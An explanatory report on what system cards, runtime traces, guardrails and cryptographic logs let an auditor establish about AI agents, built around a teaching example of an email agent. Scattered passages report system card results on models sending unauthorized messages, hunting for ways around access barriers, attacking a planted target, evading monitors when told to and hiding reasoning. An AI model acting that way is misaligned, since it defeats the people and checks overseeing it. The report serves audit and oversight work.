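# What system cards, runtime traces, guardrails and cryptographic attestations let an auditor establish about an AI system

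## What an auditor is asked to establish

An auditor, someone outside the team that runs an AI system, checks claims about the system against evidence. The claims come from product documentation, answers to procurement questions and incident reports. Many of them now concern agents, which are AI systems that act through tools, for instance by sending email or running code. An agent can send a message, delete a file or make a payment by mistake, so the auditor has to find out what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

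*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through one such claim, using records constructed for teaching. A firm runs an agent that summarizes the documents in a folder and emails them, and states that "a person approves every external email". On March 6, 2026, the agent sends an attachment to a press address after someone confirms in the agent's chat window. The mail gateway logs the delivery. The firm's authorization server issues permissions, called grants, which can name the exact action they cover. Its log holds no grant for this email.

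An auditor cannot tell from the firm's statement whether a person approved the action. The statement doesn't specify whether a click in the chat window counts as approval or only a grant does, which period "every" covers, which version of the firm's rules applied, or whose log is authoritative. Two careful auditors could therefore read the same logs and reach opposite conclusions.

### A claim that can be checked

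Zhao calls a claim auditable once the operator and the auditor have fixed four things, before anyone opens a log:

- The policy and its version. The firm's policy P-7, version 3, requires every email with an attachment to an outside address to fall within a grant that names the recipient and the file, and that a signed-in person approved before sending.
- The actions and the period. Here these are the emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm from March 1 to March 31, 2026.
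- The records needed and who writes them. The auditor must be able to obtain the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.
- The decision rule, which links the records to a verdict. Under the rule for P-7, a single email without a valid grant defeats the claim.

Rewritten this way, the firm's claim is that all the agent's March emails that carried an attachment and went to an outside address complied with version 3 of P-7. This is narrower than the firm's original claim, since it excludes emails without attachments, and one approval may cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. A customer who relied on the original claim would want to know about both differences. Some claims can't be audited at all. For example, "Our agent is safe" names no policy that an auditor could check the records against.

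The method comes from accountancy. Before taking a job under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of historical accounts, a practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. Zhao borrows those two tests but leaves out sampling and materiality (how large an error has to be before it matters), so a claim about "every email" must hold for every email without exception.

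An audit of the claim can end in one of three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that even one email in scope broke the policy. The press email contradicts it, provided the server's log of grants is complete for the time in question, since an incomplete log might be missing the grant. The claim is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records captured every email in scope and that each one conformed. To show this, the auditor would match every March delivery in the gateway's log to a valid grant and confirm that no email could leave by another route. The claim is *undecidable* if the records cannot settle it, for example because a storage migration destroyed the server's log for the hour in which an email went out and no other record mentions a grant. The auditor would then report the lost log as the reason for the verdict.

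A weakness of this arrangement is that an operator that keeps few records will rarely see its claims contradicted. Zhao proposes reporting a lost log as a failing separate from the verdict, but leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records lack the evidence to decide a claim. A buyer could settle that with a contract term that treats an undecidable verdict as a failure. None of the verdicts determines what the approver understood when clicking or who is legally liable.

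### Four artifacts and six questions

Operators and developers offer four kinds of artifact as evidence. A system card is a developer's published report on a model or system, covering its tests, risks and safeguards at release. It describes the product before any customer's agent has used it. A runtime trace is a step-by-step log of the model calls and tool calls in one run, with their arguments and results. The harness, the software that runs the agent and calls tools for the model, usually writes the trace.

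A guardrail is a check on inputs, tool calls or outputs that can allow, change or block them. In the email firm, a guardrail might hold any message to an outside address until someone confirms it. An attestation is a signed or mathematically provable statement that particular code or a particular model produced a result. For example, a trusted execution environment, which is a hardware-isolated area of a computer, can sign a statement of which code it loaded.

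To compare artifacts this different, an auditor can put the same six questions to each.

| Question | What answers it | A record that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Which system ran? | Identifiers of the model, tools and controls in the run's record, matched to the documented ones | A report on the model that omits the approval step the firm built around it |
| What did it do? | Each action with its arguments and result | A log of a database call without the query or the data returned |
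| In what context? | The retries, blocks, approvals and handoffs around the action | A log of a sent email that omits an earlier version a policy check blocked |
| Did that meet the policy? | Every field the policy depends on | A log with no approval field, where the policy demands approval |
| Who authorized it and answers for it? | The chain from the user through agents and tools to the outside service | A log that names the agent that made a call and omits the agent that delegated the task |
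| Can the evidence be trusted? | Protection against later changes | A database table that an administrator can edit unnoticed |

The questions from "What did it do?" downward follow the five dimensions that Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set out in *Auditable Agents*: action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity. They argue that all five are necessary, because each can fail while the others hold, and that any proposed sixth either reduces to one of them or, like privacy, constrains the audit. On that view, the system's identity might belong under context. It is a separate question here because a finding about one version of an agent may not hold for the next, and a firm can provide excellent documentation of a system other than the one it runs. Zhao likewise treats "The deployed agent is the one we documented" as a claim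 that needs its own evidence.

The answers depend on one another. If the evidence is untrustworthy, the other answers are unreliable too, and an auditor has to establish the action and its context before judging whether it complied with policy. Nian and colleagues also prove that if a policy depends on a field missing from all the relevant steps in the record, compliance is undecidable however many events the log contains. For example, a firm that logged a million emails without their recipients could not check a rule about recipients.

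The proposition concerns rules that a machine can check, such as one that a certain tool requires prior approval from the user. A rule that an email must disclose no identifying information requires a judgment about meaning, which complete fields alone cannot provide. A record may also answer only part of the question about authority. For example, a grant can establish who permitted an email while the record omits which agent or tool chose to send it.

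### When a record exists and who writes it

Before a run, the auditor can read code and configuration. In Zhao's example, the list of tools open to the agent puts no limit on the recipient's domain, so the agent can email anyone, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The auditor learns from this what the agent could do, but can't decide the claim about March, because a configuration contains no emails. During a run, a monitor or guardrail can detect and stop actions as they happen, but only those that pass through the software it watches. Afterward, the auditor can combine logs from several systems and examine the whole run, but can no longer collect evidence that nobody captured at the time.

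Besides timing, how far an auditor can trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it, so Zhao's definition requires named writers. The only record of approval for the press email is an entry that the agent's own interface wrote. Firms have long avoided relying on this kind of record for payments. One person approves a payment, another makes it, and the approval goes into a record that the payer does not control. For an agent, the equivalent is a second writer that keeps its own record of the same events and is outside the control of the agent and its harness. The mail gateway is one such writer, since it logs deliveries regardless of what the agent's log contains.

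In the example, the gateway and the authorization server belong to the firm but are run by teams other than the agent's. That separation is enough for an auditor who doubts the agent or the team behind it, but an auditor who doubts the firm itself needs records written by someone outside the firm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in audits of whole AI companies. It proposes four assurance levels, with auditors relying more on information from the company at the lower ones. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out material deception by the company, and the paper judges the top two levels not yet feasible.

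### Hashes, signatures and chains

Three techniques recur when someone offers a log as proof. The simplest is the hash, a short string of fixed length that a function computes from a file or message of any size. The same input always gives the same hash, and a good function makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash, so in practice changing even one comma changes the hash. The mail gateway in Zhao's example computes the hash of every attachment it delivers. The auditor compares this hash with the one in the grant to check whether the delivered file is the approved file, without opening it.

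A signer computes a digital signature from a message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message. It doesn't show that the message is true, because the signer can sign a false message in the same way.

A hash chain links the entries of a log by storing in each entry the hash of the one before. Take a log with three entries, where H is the hash function:

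| Entry | Event | Stored hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens the folder | none | h₁ = H(entry 1) |
| 2 | Agent emails a summary to the outside lawyer | h₁ | h₂ = H(entry 2, including h₁) |
| 3 | Agent emails a document to the press address | h₂ | h₃ = H(entry 3, including h₂) |

If someone later alters the recipient in entry 2, the entry's hash will no longer be h₂. Entry 3 still stores h₂, so an auditor who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 also causes a mismatch.

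Deleting entry 3 instead leaves a log that passes the check, because entries 1 and 2 are still consistent with each other. The log's owner can also alter entry 2 and recompute everything after it. To detect either change, the auditor needs a checkpoint, here a copy of h₃ that an outside party received at the time, because neither altered log ends in h₃. Signatures on the entries prevent an intruder without the private key from rewriting them, but they don't stop the owner, who has the key.

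Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection, from weakest to strongest, as none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, or signed. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

### Integrity and completeness

All of this protects integrity, the property that a record has not changed since its writer made it. It does not ensure completeness, the property that every relevant event is in the record. If the harness had never written the third of the three entries, the log would end at entry 2 and omit the agent's email to the press address. The chain and signatures would still verify, and an outside party's checkpoint would still match because it would be the hash of the same incomplete log. Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that no signing or chaining of the audited party's own entries can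 establish completeness.

Financial auditors make a similar distinction under ISA 315 between occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, and completeness, meaning that every event that should have been recorded was. They test completeness by starting from an independent source and tracing its items into the books. The auditor of the email agent can test completeness by looking for each of the gateway's deliveries in the agent's log, and occurrence by looking for each logged email in the gateway's records. A delivery missing from the agent's log is a lead that the auditor could not have found from that log alone. However, the gateway records only the mail that passes through it, so if the agent can also send mail through a website in a browser, the gateway's log may be incomplete too.

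### The demand for outside auditors

Governments have begun to call for outside auditors because companies that check their own work have a poor record in other industries, and because much of the relevant detail is confidential, so publication cannot replace an independent check. Brundage and colleagues give the same reasons. Illinois has gone furthest. Its SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires annual independent audits from January 1, 2028 of developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. The audits test compliance with the developer's safety framework, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. California's AB 1405 regulates the auditors instead. It doesn't require anyone to commission an audit, but from January 1, 2029 only registered auditors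 may conduct audits that assess controls needed for compliance with state law, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An executive order of September 18 sped up work on the registry. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives the registry's deadline as December 1, 2027, while Mondaq gives that date in one place and May 1 in another. Six companies also signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026 that provides for third-party auditors. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House announced on December 3 that the companies had agreed to hire an external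 auditor by the end of that month. These measures chiefly concern controls and safety frameworks. A customer who wants to check a particular firm's email agent will usually have to negotiate for the logs, and Zhao advises buyers to ask vendors whether the buyer, or an auditor the buyer appoints, can obtain them.

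## Reading a system card

Developers publish system cards, so customers don't have to negotiate for them. Suppose the email firm builds its agent on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and offers OpenAI's card as evidence that the agent handles outside mail safely. The auditor then has to find the relevant results and work out how far each one applies to the firm's agent.

### From model cards to system cards

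In a paper that circulated from 2018 and appeared at a conference in 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that explains what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues recount in *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) that Meta later argued for documenting whole systems, because risk also comes from the data that goes into a model and the product around it. Meta published 22 system cards for general users, on products such as the Facebook and Instagram feeds. OpenAI and Anthropic use "system card" for the much longer technical reports they publish with new models.

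### What a 2026 card contains

Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 with the model on September 22. Its summary opens with the dangers covered by the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules on severe risks. Anthropic treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. It judges that the model is far from able to replace Anthropic's research staff, and that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) is low. The rest of the summary covers hacking ability, harmful requests, user wellbeing, political even-handedness and the model's behavior as an agent.

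Some of these conclusions rest on evidence outside the card. For the risk from misalignment, Anthropic refers readers to its *Risk Report* (2026), a redacted document from August. An auditor who relied on the card's conclusion about this risk would need to check how far the report's argument covers a model released a month later.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers similar ground, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), health advice, factual errors and alignment. OpenAI also explains why Astra is its first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The section on training data is much less detailed, mentioning diverse datasets and filtering, partly to reduce personal information.

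The Astra card has also changed since its release. By September 29, OpenAI had logged six updates. One corrected scores on a health benchmark that OpenAI had misconfigured, and another added an appendix on dots, a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 has a similar log. In it, Anthropic admitted training the model on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, after first reporting that it had used only the public training set. The scores came from a semi-private set that it had not trained on. An auditor who cites a card should therefore record the date of the copy.

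### Checking one result

For the email firm, the most relevant numbers in the Astra card come from simulated workplaces. OpenAI gave its models tasks in email, messaging, browsing and sales applications, and measured how often they took harmful actions that nobody had authorized. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the model should stop and ask the user, for example before sending certain messages. GPT-5.6 Sol is an earlier OpenAI model.

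| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misaligned outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

To interpret the 1.4% figure, the auditor has to establish the exact claim, which version of the model was tested, what harness and safeguards were in place, who ran the test, and whether the deployed system matches the tested one. Without these details, a firm can't infer from the figure that 14 of every 1,000 emails will go out without authority.

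The claim is narrower than the firm's reading. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, similar resources and complex permissions, so 1.4% is a failure rate on difficult cases and can't be applied to ordinary mail. The rows also have different denominators, since Sol's rate for transactions alone is twice its overall rate. "Unauthorized" is OpenAI's category, so an email that the user confirmed in the chat window might well count as authorized in this test, even though that confirmation alone doesn't satisfy the firm's policy P-7.

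Two documents from one developer can give different figures for the same test. In another test in the card, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking puzzles and planted an easier target in the testing infrastructure, which the models were not supposed to attack. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it answers. In the launch announcement, OpenAI gives 48% for what appears to be the same test, in a sentence that mentions no effort setting. Both documents give Astra's rate as zero.

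An auditor can't always tell from a model's name which version was tested. To measure how well Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic tested a variant with reduced safety training, so the result shows what the underlying model can do, not how the released model responds. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch, so the Sol columns above may not match the figures it first published for Sol.

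The harness and safeguards can differ between tests in the same card, as they do in Astra's:

| Test of Astra | Setup |
|---|---|
| Challenging requests based on real use | No system-level safeguards |
| Conversations with users under 18 | Under-18 protections on |
| Jailbreaks | No production safeguards |
| Prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads), with the security company Gray Swan | A version with safeguards enabled |
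| Obeying restrictions and warnings | No system-level safeguards |
| Honesty about its own work | Without the standard instructions in OpenAI's own products |
| Simulated workplaces | With and without the confirmation policy |

A poor score without safeguards may overstate the danger to users of the finished product, while a good score may depend on a safeguard that a particular customer lacks. OpenAI's users get the confirmation policy by default, but the email firm has its own harness, so the auditor would have to check whether the agent receives those instructions. Even if it does, the instructions can't block the model from sending a message, and Astra still sent unauthorized messages in the test.

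Who ran a test matters because the developer has an interest in the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before release, and the card includes its summary. METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement and asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating AI research at Anthropic. It had ten business days of access to the model for its capability tests, which used five tasks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and another firm, Frontier Design, as external evaluators, and someone who read only that could easily assume a broader check.

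The system described in a card can also differ greatly from the one deployed, as with Opus 5.5. Anthropic found that the model equaled or beat Claude Mythos 5.1, which had been one of its strongest models at hacking, on every cyber evaluation in the card. But most cybersecurity tasks that customers send to Opus 5.5 go to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), so a security firm that bought Opus 5.5 because of those scores would mostly get answers from a different model.

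Safeguards can vary between customers using the same model. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic stops API users from editing the model's earlier context, but only on accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Two firms could both truthfully say they run Opus 5.5, yet have different protections.

### One model, two scores

A result applies to the configuration that was tested. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on September 3, 2026, the day the model was released. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in its context.

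OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99% in a sentence that doesn't name the harness. Both of the foundation's scores are valid, but for different purposes. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, so a buyer should use it to compare Astra with a competitor's model. The higher score is more informative for someone who will run Astra with OpenAI's context features. The email firm, which has its own harness, can't assume it would get either score. The 37-point difference comes entirely from software around the model, and a card that gave only the model's name and a score would leave it out.

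### What zero failures can show

Several of Astra's results are zeros. The model never tried to get around a refusal by Auto-review, a second model that checks certain commands before they run, and took no destructive action in the simulated workplaces. A zero is stronger evidence that a behavior doesn't happen when it comes from more trials, though readers tend to take any zero as proof.

If a model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this chance is 5% when p is about 1%. An auditor who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. This upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. At a 1% failure rate, an agent would fail in about 100 of 10,000 actions.

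| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95%) | Failures in 10,000 actions at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | about 300 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 10 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 1 |

Even after 30,000 clean trials, the auditor could not rule out a rate of one bad email in 10,000, which would be enough to disprove the firm's claim about March. The auditor also can't tell from a rate which emails were bad. If the auditor knew that exactly 1% of the agent's emails broke the policy, the press email could still be among the other 99%.

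The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the agent's actual work. Running the same scenario 300 times mostly measures that scenario. OpenAI says its hacking test provides limited evidence about other tasks because it used only two planted targets. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would at work. In a September 9 update to the card, OpenAI added that the absence of failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on test awareness.

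Nonzero rates depend on how the tester counts attempts. Astra withstood 99.79% of OpenAI's automated prompt injections, averaged per query. On Gray Swan's set of 1,810 attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. The two sets contain different attacks, so neither figure can be calculated from the other. But the auditor should be more concerned about an attacker who can send the email agent fifteen malicious documents than one who can send a single document, and a per-query average understates that risk.

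### What reviewers found missing

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of AI models rely on public information, which rarely includes the precise conditions of a test. Outsiders also usually cannot tell whether the developer softened or withheld negative findings. When a developer admits outside testers, the contract is usually custom-made and its terms are seldom public, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. METR's note on its arrangement with Anthropic is unusually informative, since readers can at least see who could edit what.

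Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat argue that most system cards describe the model but leave out the system around it, including the servers, caches, data connectors, policy checks and monitoring. The cards also leave out controls such as access rights, isolation between users, rate limits, and how long the operator keeps logs. In their example, an assistant answers questions from a company's documents, and its risk often depends more on who may read the document database and which sources its connectors can reach than on the underlying model. The same is true of the email agent, which has an unrestricted mail tool.

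The argument rests on examples rather than a systematic count, and the 2026 cards partly address it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues wrote that few cards record changes over time, but OpenAI's log for Astra now does. OpenAI also describes how it monitors agents that use tools. However, no developer could close the gap entirely. OpenAI, for example, doesn't know how the email firm has configured its mail tool.

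ES-Trace reviewed 26 model cards, looking only at ethical sourcing. It checked pairs of one model and one aspect of sourcing, and found no evidence for 55% of them. This is consistent with Astra's short section on data. It doesn't show that the developers sourced anything unethically, and it isn't evidence about how thoroughly they report safety tests.

An official standard could make system cards more uniform. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft, AI 300-1, in July 2026. It covers how to document datasets and models and leaves whole systems to later work. The draft could lead to fuller descriptions of training data, but a firm could follow it completely without documenting its approval step, mail tool or logs.

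### The case for cards

Despite these gaps, a card is the main evidence most outsiders have of how a model tends to behave. A customer's own logs can't replace it, because they record only the situations that happened to arise, whereas a developer can put two models through the same situation many times. For example, OpenAI tested what its models do after hitting a barrier such as an access-denied error. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained Astra on the test. The results are good evidence that Astra respects restrictions more often than Sol, and they may be the evidence that matters most to a firm choosing between the two.

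OpenAI advises against comparing scores across its system cards because its policies, datasets and graders change. Instead, it tests older models again for each new card. Comparing cards from different developers is even harder. Sidhpurwala and colleagues found that sections, metrics and risk categories differ between companies.

Cards also contain unfavorable findings. Anthropic reports that, without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model it evaluated as an agent. OpenAI reports that Astra can evade some of its monitors when told to try, and is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. A company has little reason to invent findings like these, so an auditor can give them more weight than favorable ones.

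Such an admission can also change how to read a favorable result elsewhere in the card. OpenAI simulated Astra's deployment on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and found about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as for Sol. It assigned the flags by judging the model's chain of thought. If Astra reveals less in its chain of thought, some of the drop could be due to misbehavior becoming harder to see. The tests that measure actions directly also show an improvement, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

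### Proposals for better cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every score come with the details readers need to interpret it. It introduces a public tool that combines test results, benchmark descriptions and model information. The tool traces each score through up to five levels. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH to a particular leaderboard, then to a 500-problem version of the benchmark, then to its advanced problems, and finally to accuracy as the measure. It also flags missing test settings, sparse documentation, results that only one party has reported, and scores that may not be comparable.

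Reuel and colleagues applied the tool to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt template or the limit on output length. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

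These figures suggest that the two ARC-AGI-3 scores are a visible case of a common problem, but there are two reasons for caution. A blank field might mean that the developer never published a setting, or that nobody entered it in the databases the tool draws on. The 51.9% comes from the small share of results that more than one organization had reported, and organizations may choose to repeat the results they doubt. Evaluation Cards would help an auditor find the version, the harness and the tester faster. They can't supply settings that a developer keeps private, and they describe benchmark runs, so they wouldn't help with the firm's mail tool.

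Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card for agent systems, which covers the system that a firm actually runs. The email firm could use one to disclose which of its systems keep logs and that nobody outside the firm holds a copy. A buyer would then know before signing a contract whether a claim like the one about March could ever be settled. But the firm fills in the card itself, so if the card states that the gateway logs every delivery, an auditor would still have to test that against deliveries that recipients can confirm.

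Both kinds of card would go out of date whenever the system changed. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest that software should generate a new card automatically each time a firm builds and deploys its system. The software would take the model version, guardrail settings and list of known hazards from the files that control the deployment. The firm would then sign the card and publish it with a version number. This card would match the deployed system more closely than a card produced under either of the other proposals, provided that the firm doesn't change the live system outside this process.

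### The six questions

Of the six questions an auditor can ask about an artifact, a system card helps most with which system ran. It describes a model and the conditions under which the developer tested it. The auditor still needs the firm's records to show that the agent called that model in March, and with which tools and instructions. Cryptographic methods can tie an evaluation to a particular model, which would establish part of the link between the model tested and the model the agent called.

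The developer has no record of the firm's emails, so the card can't show what the agent did, in what context, whether the action met the policy or who authorized it. The auditor can still use the card to decide what to look for. Astra sent unauthorized messages in 1.4% of adversarial tests even when instructed to ask first, so the auditor should not assume a message was approved because the agent had those instructions, and should look for an authorization for each message delivered.

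Publishing a system card makes later changes to it easier to detect, because outsiders can keep dated copies and compare them. The developer keeps most of the test records behind the numbers. An auditor who doubted the 1.4% figure would need those records, or enough access to rerun the test.

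## Reading a runtime trace

The model's developer has no record of the email firm's messages, so an auditor who wants to know what the agent did in March has to start with the firm's record, the runtime trace.

### How a harness writes a trace

A language model only produces text, so the harness has to carry out any action the model requests, such as sending an email. The harness sends the model its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools. If the model replies with a request to send an email, the harness runs the mail tool with the recipient and attachment from the request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

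Logging code in the harness writes a span for each of these steps. A span records one operation, with its start and end times and a link to the larger operation it belongs to. A tool call, for example, belongs to a run of the agent. All the spans from one run form its trace.

On a hosted agent platform, the vendor runs the loop on its own servers. The firm's software may record only the request it sent and the answer it received, so the auditor has to ask the vendor for the steps in between.

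OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for records of this kind. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sorts the fields of a model call by how strongly it asks for them:

| Level | Examples of fields |
|---|---|
| Required | The type of operation, the provider's name |
| Required in some cases | The model requested, the conversation's ID, the type of any error |
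| Recommended | The model that answered, the amount of text in and out, the reason the model stopped |
| Opt-in | The instructions, the messages to and from the model, the definitions of its tools |

The trace has separate fields for the requested model and the model that answered because the two can differ. For example, Anthropic routes most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 to an older model. A trace that recorded only the requested model could mislead an auditor about which model ran.

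The messages in a trace contain each tool call's ID, the tool's name and its arguments. The result has the same ID, so a reader can match it to the call. But messages are recorded only if the firm opts in, because they often contain personal or sensitive information, and logging software may shorten them. A firm can therefore follow the conventions without keeping a record of whom its agent emailed.

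The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that this repository still had no official release on August 21. Logging software that predates the latest changes should keep its old field names until someone switches it over, so two programs in the same firm may use different names for the same field. The auditor should check which version of the conventions each program follows before reporting that a field is missing.

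Many firms send their traces to a separate product for storage and search. Honeycomb, which sells one, advises customers in its documentation to mark an operation as failed when a tool call inside it fails, which makes failures easier to find. If an agent's fields don't match the conventions, customers can rename them before the trace reaches Honeycomb. In that case, the auditor sees a converted copy and should ask for the conversion rules.

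The auditor should also ask whether the firm stores every trace. Engineers often keep only a sample to save money, and the conventions identify some fields as useful for choosing which traces to keep. A sample of one trace in ten may be plenty for finding bugs, but it can't support a claim about every email.

### A trace of one email

Zhao's example includes a March 4 email that complied with the firm's policy, P-7. The table below shows a simplified trace of that run. The agent's version, the user and the details of the email come from Zhao, and the other entries are illustrative.

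| Span | Contents | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Agent run | Agent: doc-agent 2.4.1. User: alvarez | Which build ran, and for whose account |
| Model call | Model requested, model that answered. Stopped to call a tool | Whether the firm documented this model |
| Tool call: read file | File name, text of the file | What the agent had read before the email |
| Model call | Stopped to call a tool | The model asked to send an email, but nothing had left yet |
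| Tool call: send email | Time: 10:02:14. Recipient: the outside lawyer. Attachment hash: 9f2c… Correlation ID: tx-19. Grant: g-5531. Result: accepted | What the agent sent, to whom, and under which grant |

Only the last span records the email. The model call before it is a request, which the harness might have refused, so an auditor who counted requests could count emails that were never sent. "Accepted" means the mail tool took the message. To confirm delivery, the auditor looks up the email in the mail gateway's log by its correlation ID, an identifier that different systems attach to the same action. The log records delivery at 10:02:15.

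An auditor also needs to check the grant number, since the harness could log a number for a grant that doesn't exist. In this case, the authorization server recorded that alvarez approved grant g-5531 at 10:02:11, three seconds before the agent sent the email. The grant it recorded was for the same recipient and file as the email.

A standard trace might not record who authorized an agent to act. *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, an article by the software vendor TinyFish, points out that OpenTelemetry has fields for the agent's identity and version but none for this authorization. The omission makes sense because developers use the format to find faults, but a firm that expects an audit has to add the missing fields itself.

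### Checking a trace against a policy

To check a set of traces against a policy, an auditor can work through four steps:

1. List the actions that the policy concerns. For P-7, these are the emails with attachments to outside addresses, and the approvals for them.
2. Check that each of these actions is in the trace.
3. Check that each entry has the fields the policy depends on. P-7 depends on the recipient, the attachment's hash, the time of sending and the grant.
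4. Look for retries, refusals, approvals and handoffs around each action, since they can change what it means.

The auditor has to write the list from the policy and the agent's tools, without looking at the trace. Someone who starts from the trace will check only the actions that the harness logged.

Nian and colleagues define measures for the last three steps. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all:

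action coverage = relevant actions in the record ÷ relevant actions that took place

Record fidelity measures how completely a trace describes the actions it records. For each recorded action, the auditor calculates the fraction of the fields needed to reconstruct it that are present, then averages these fractions.

Suppose the agent sends ten emails with attachments and the trace contains nine of them. An auditor needs five fields to reconstruct an email: the tool, the time, the recipient, the attachment's hash and the result. Each of the nine entries has all of these except the recipient. Action coverage is 90% (9/10) and record fidelity is 80% (4/5).

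Those are respectable scores, but the log is useless for checking a rule that the agent may send attachments only to the outside lawyer. All ten emails could have gone to the press, or none. A second log that scores much worse on coverage would be more useful:

| | First log | Second log |
|---|---|---|
| Emails in the log | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Needed fields in each entry | 4 of 5, no recipient | 5 of 5 |
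| Action coverage | 90% | 50% |
| Record fidelity | 80% | 100% |
| Can it show that an email broke the rule? | No | Yes, if one of the five did |
| Can it show that all ten complied? | No | No |

Nian and colleagues leave each firm to set its own minimum scores and give no guidance on how to choose them. A claim about every email requires full coverage. To calculate coverage, the auditor also needs the total number of emails, ten in this example, from a source outside the trace, such as the gateway.

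### Why one missing field can block a verdict

The first log is an instance of the proposition about missing fields that Nian and colleagues prove. To state it exactly, let F be the set of fields that a policy π requires, and S the steps in a run whose records could help to decide it. For each step s, let R(s) be the fields about that step that survive anywhere in the record. The proposition is:

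If some field f in F is missing from R(s) for every step s in S, then π is undecidable from the record.

An auditor can reach a verdict only if each required field survives for at least one step in S. The required field f survives for none of them, so the auditor cannot reach one. In the example, f is the recipient and S is the ten emails.

Nian and colleagues say this is not a deep result. It is useful in practice because an auditor can apply it before the agent has sent anything, by comparing the fields the harness logs with the fields the policy requires. If the harness doesn't log the recipient, the firm can add that field beforehand.

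The converse doesn't hold. If one of the nine entries included a recipient, the proposition would no longer apply, but the auditor still couldn't check the other eight.

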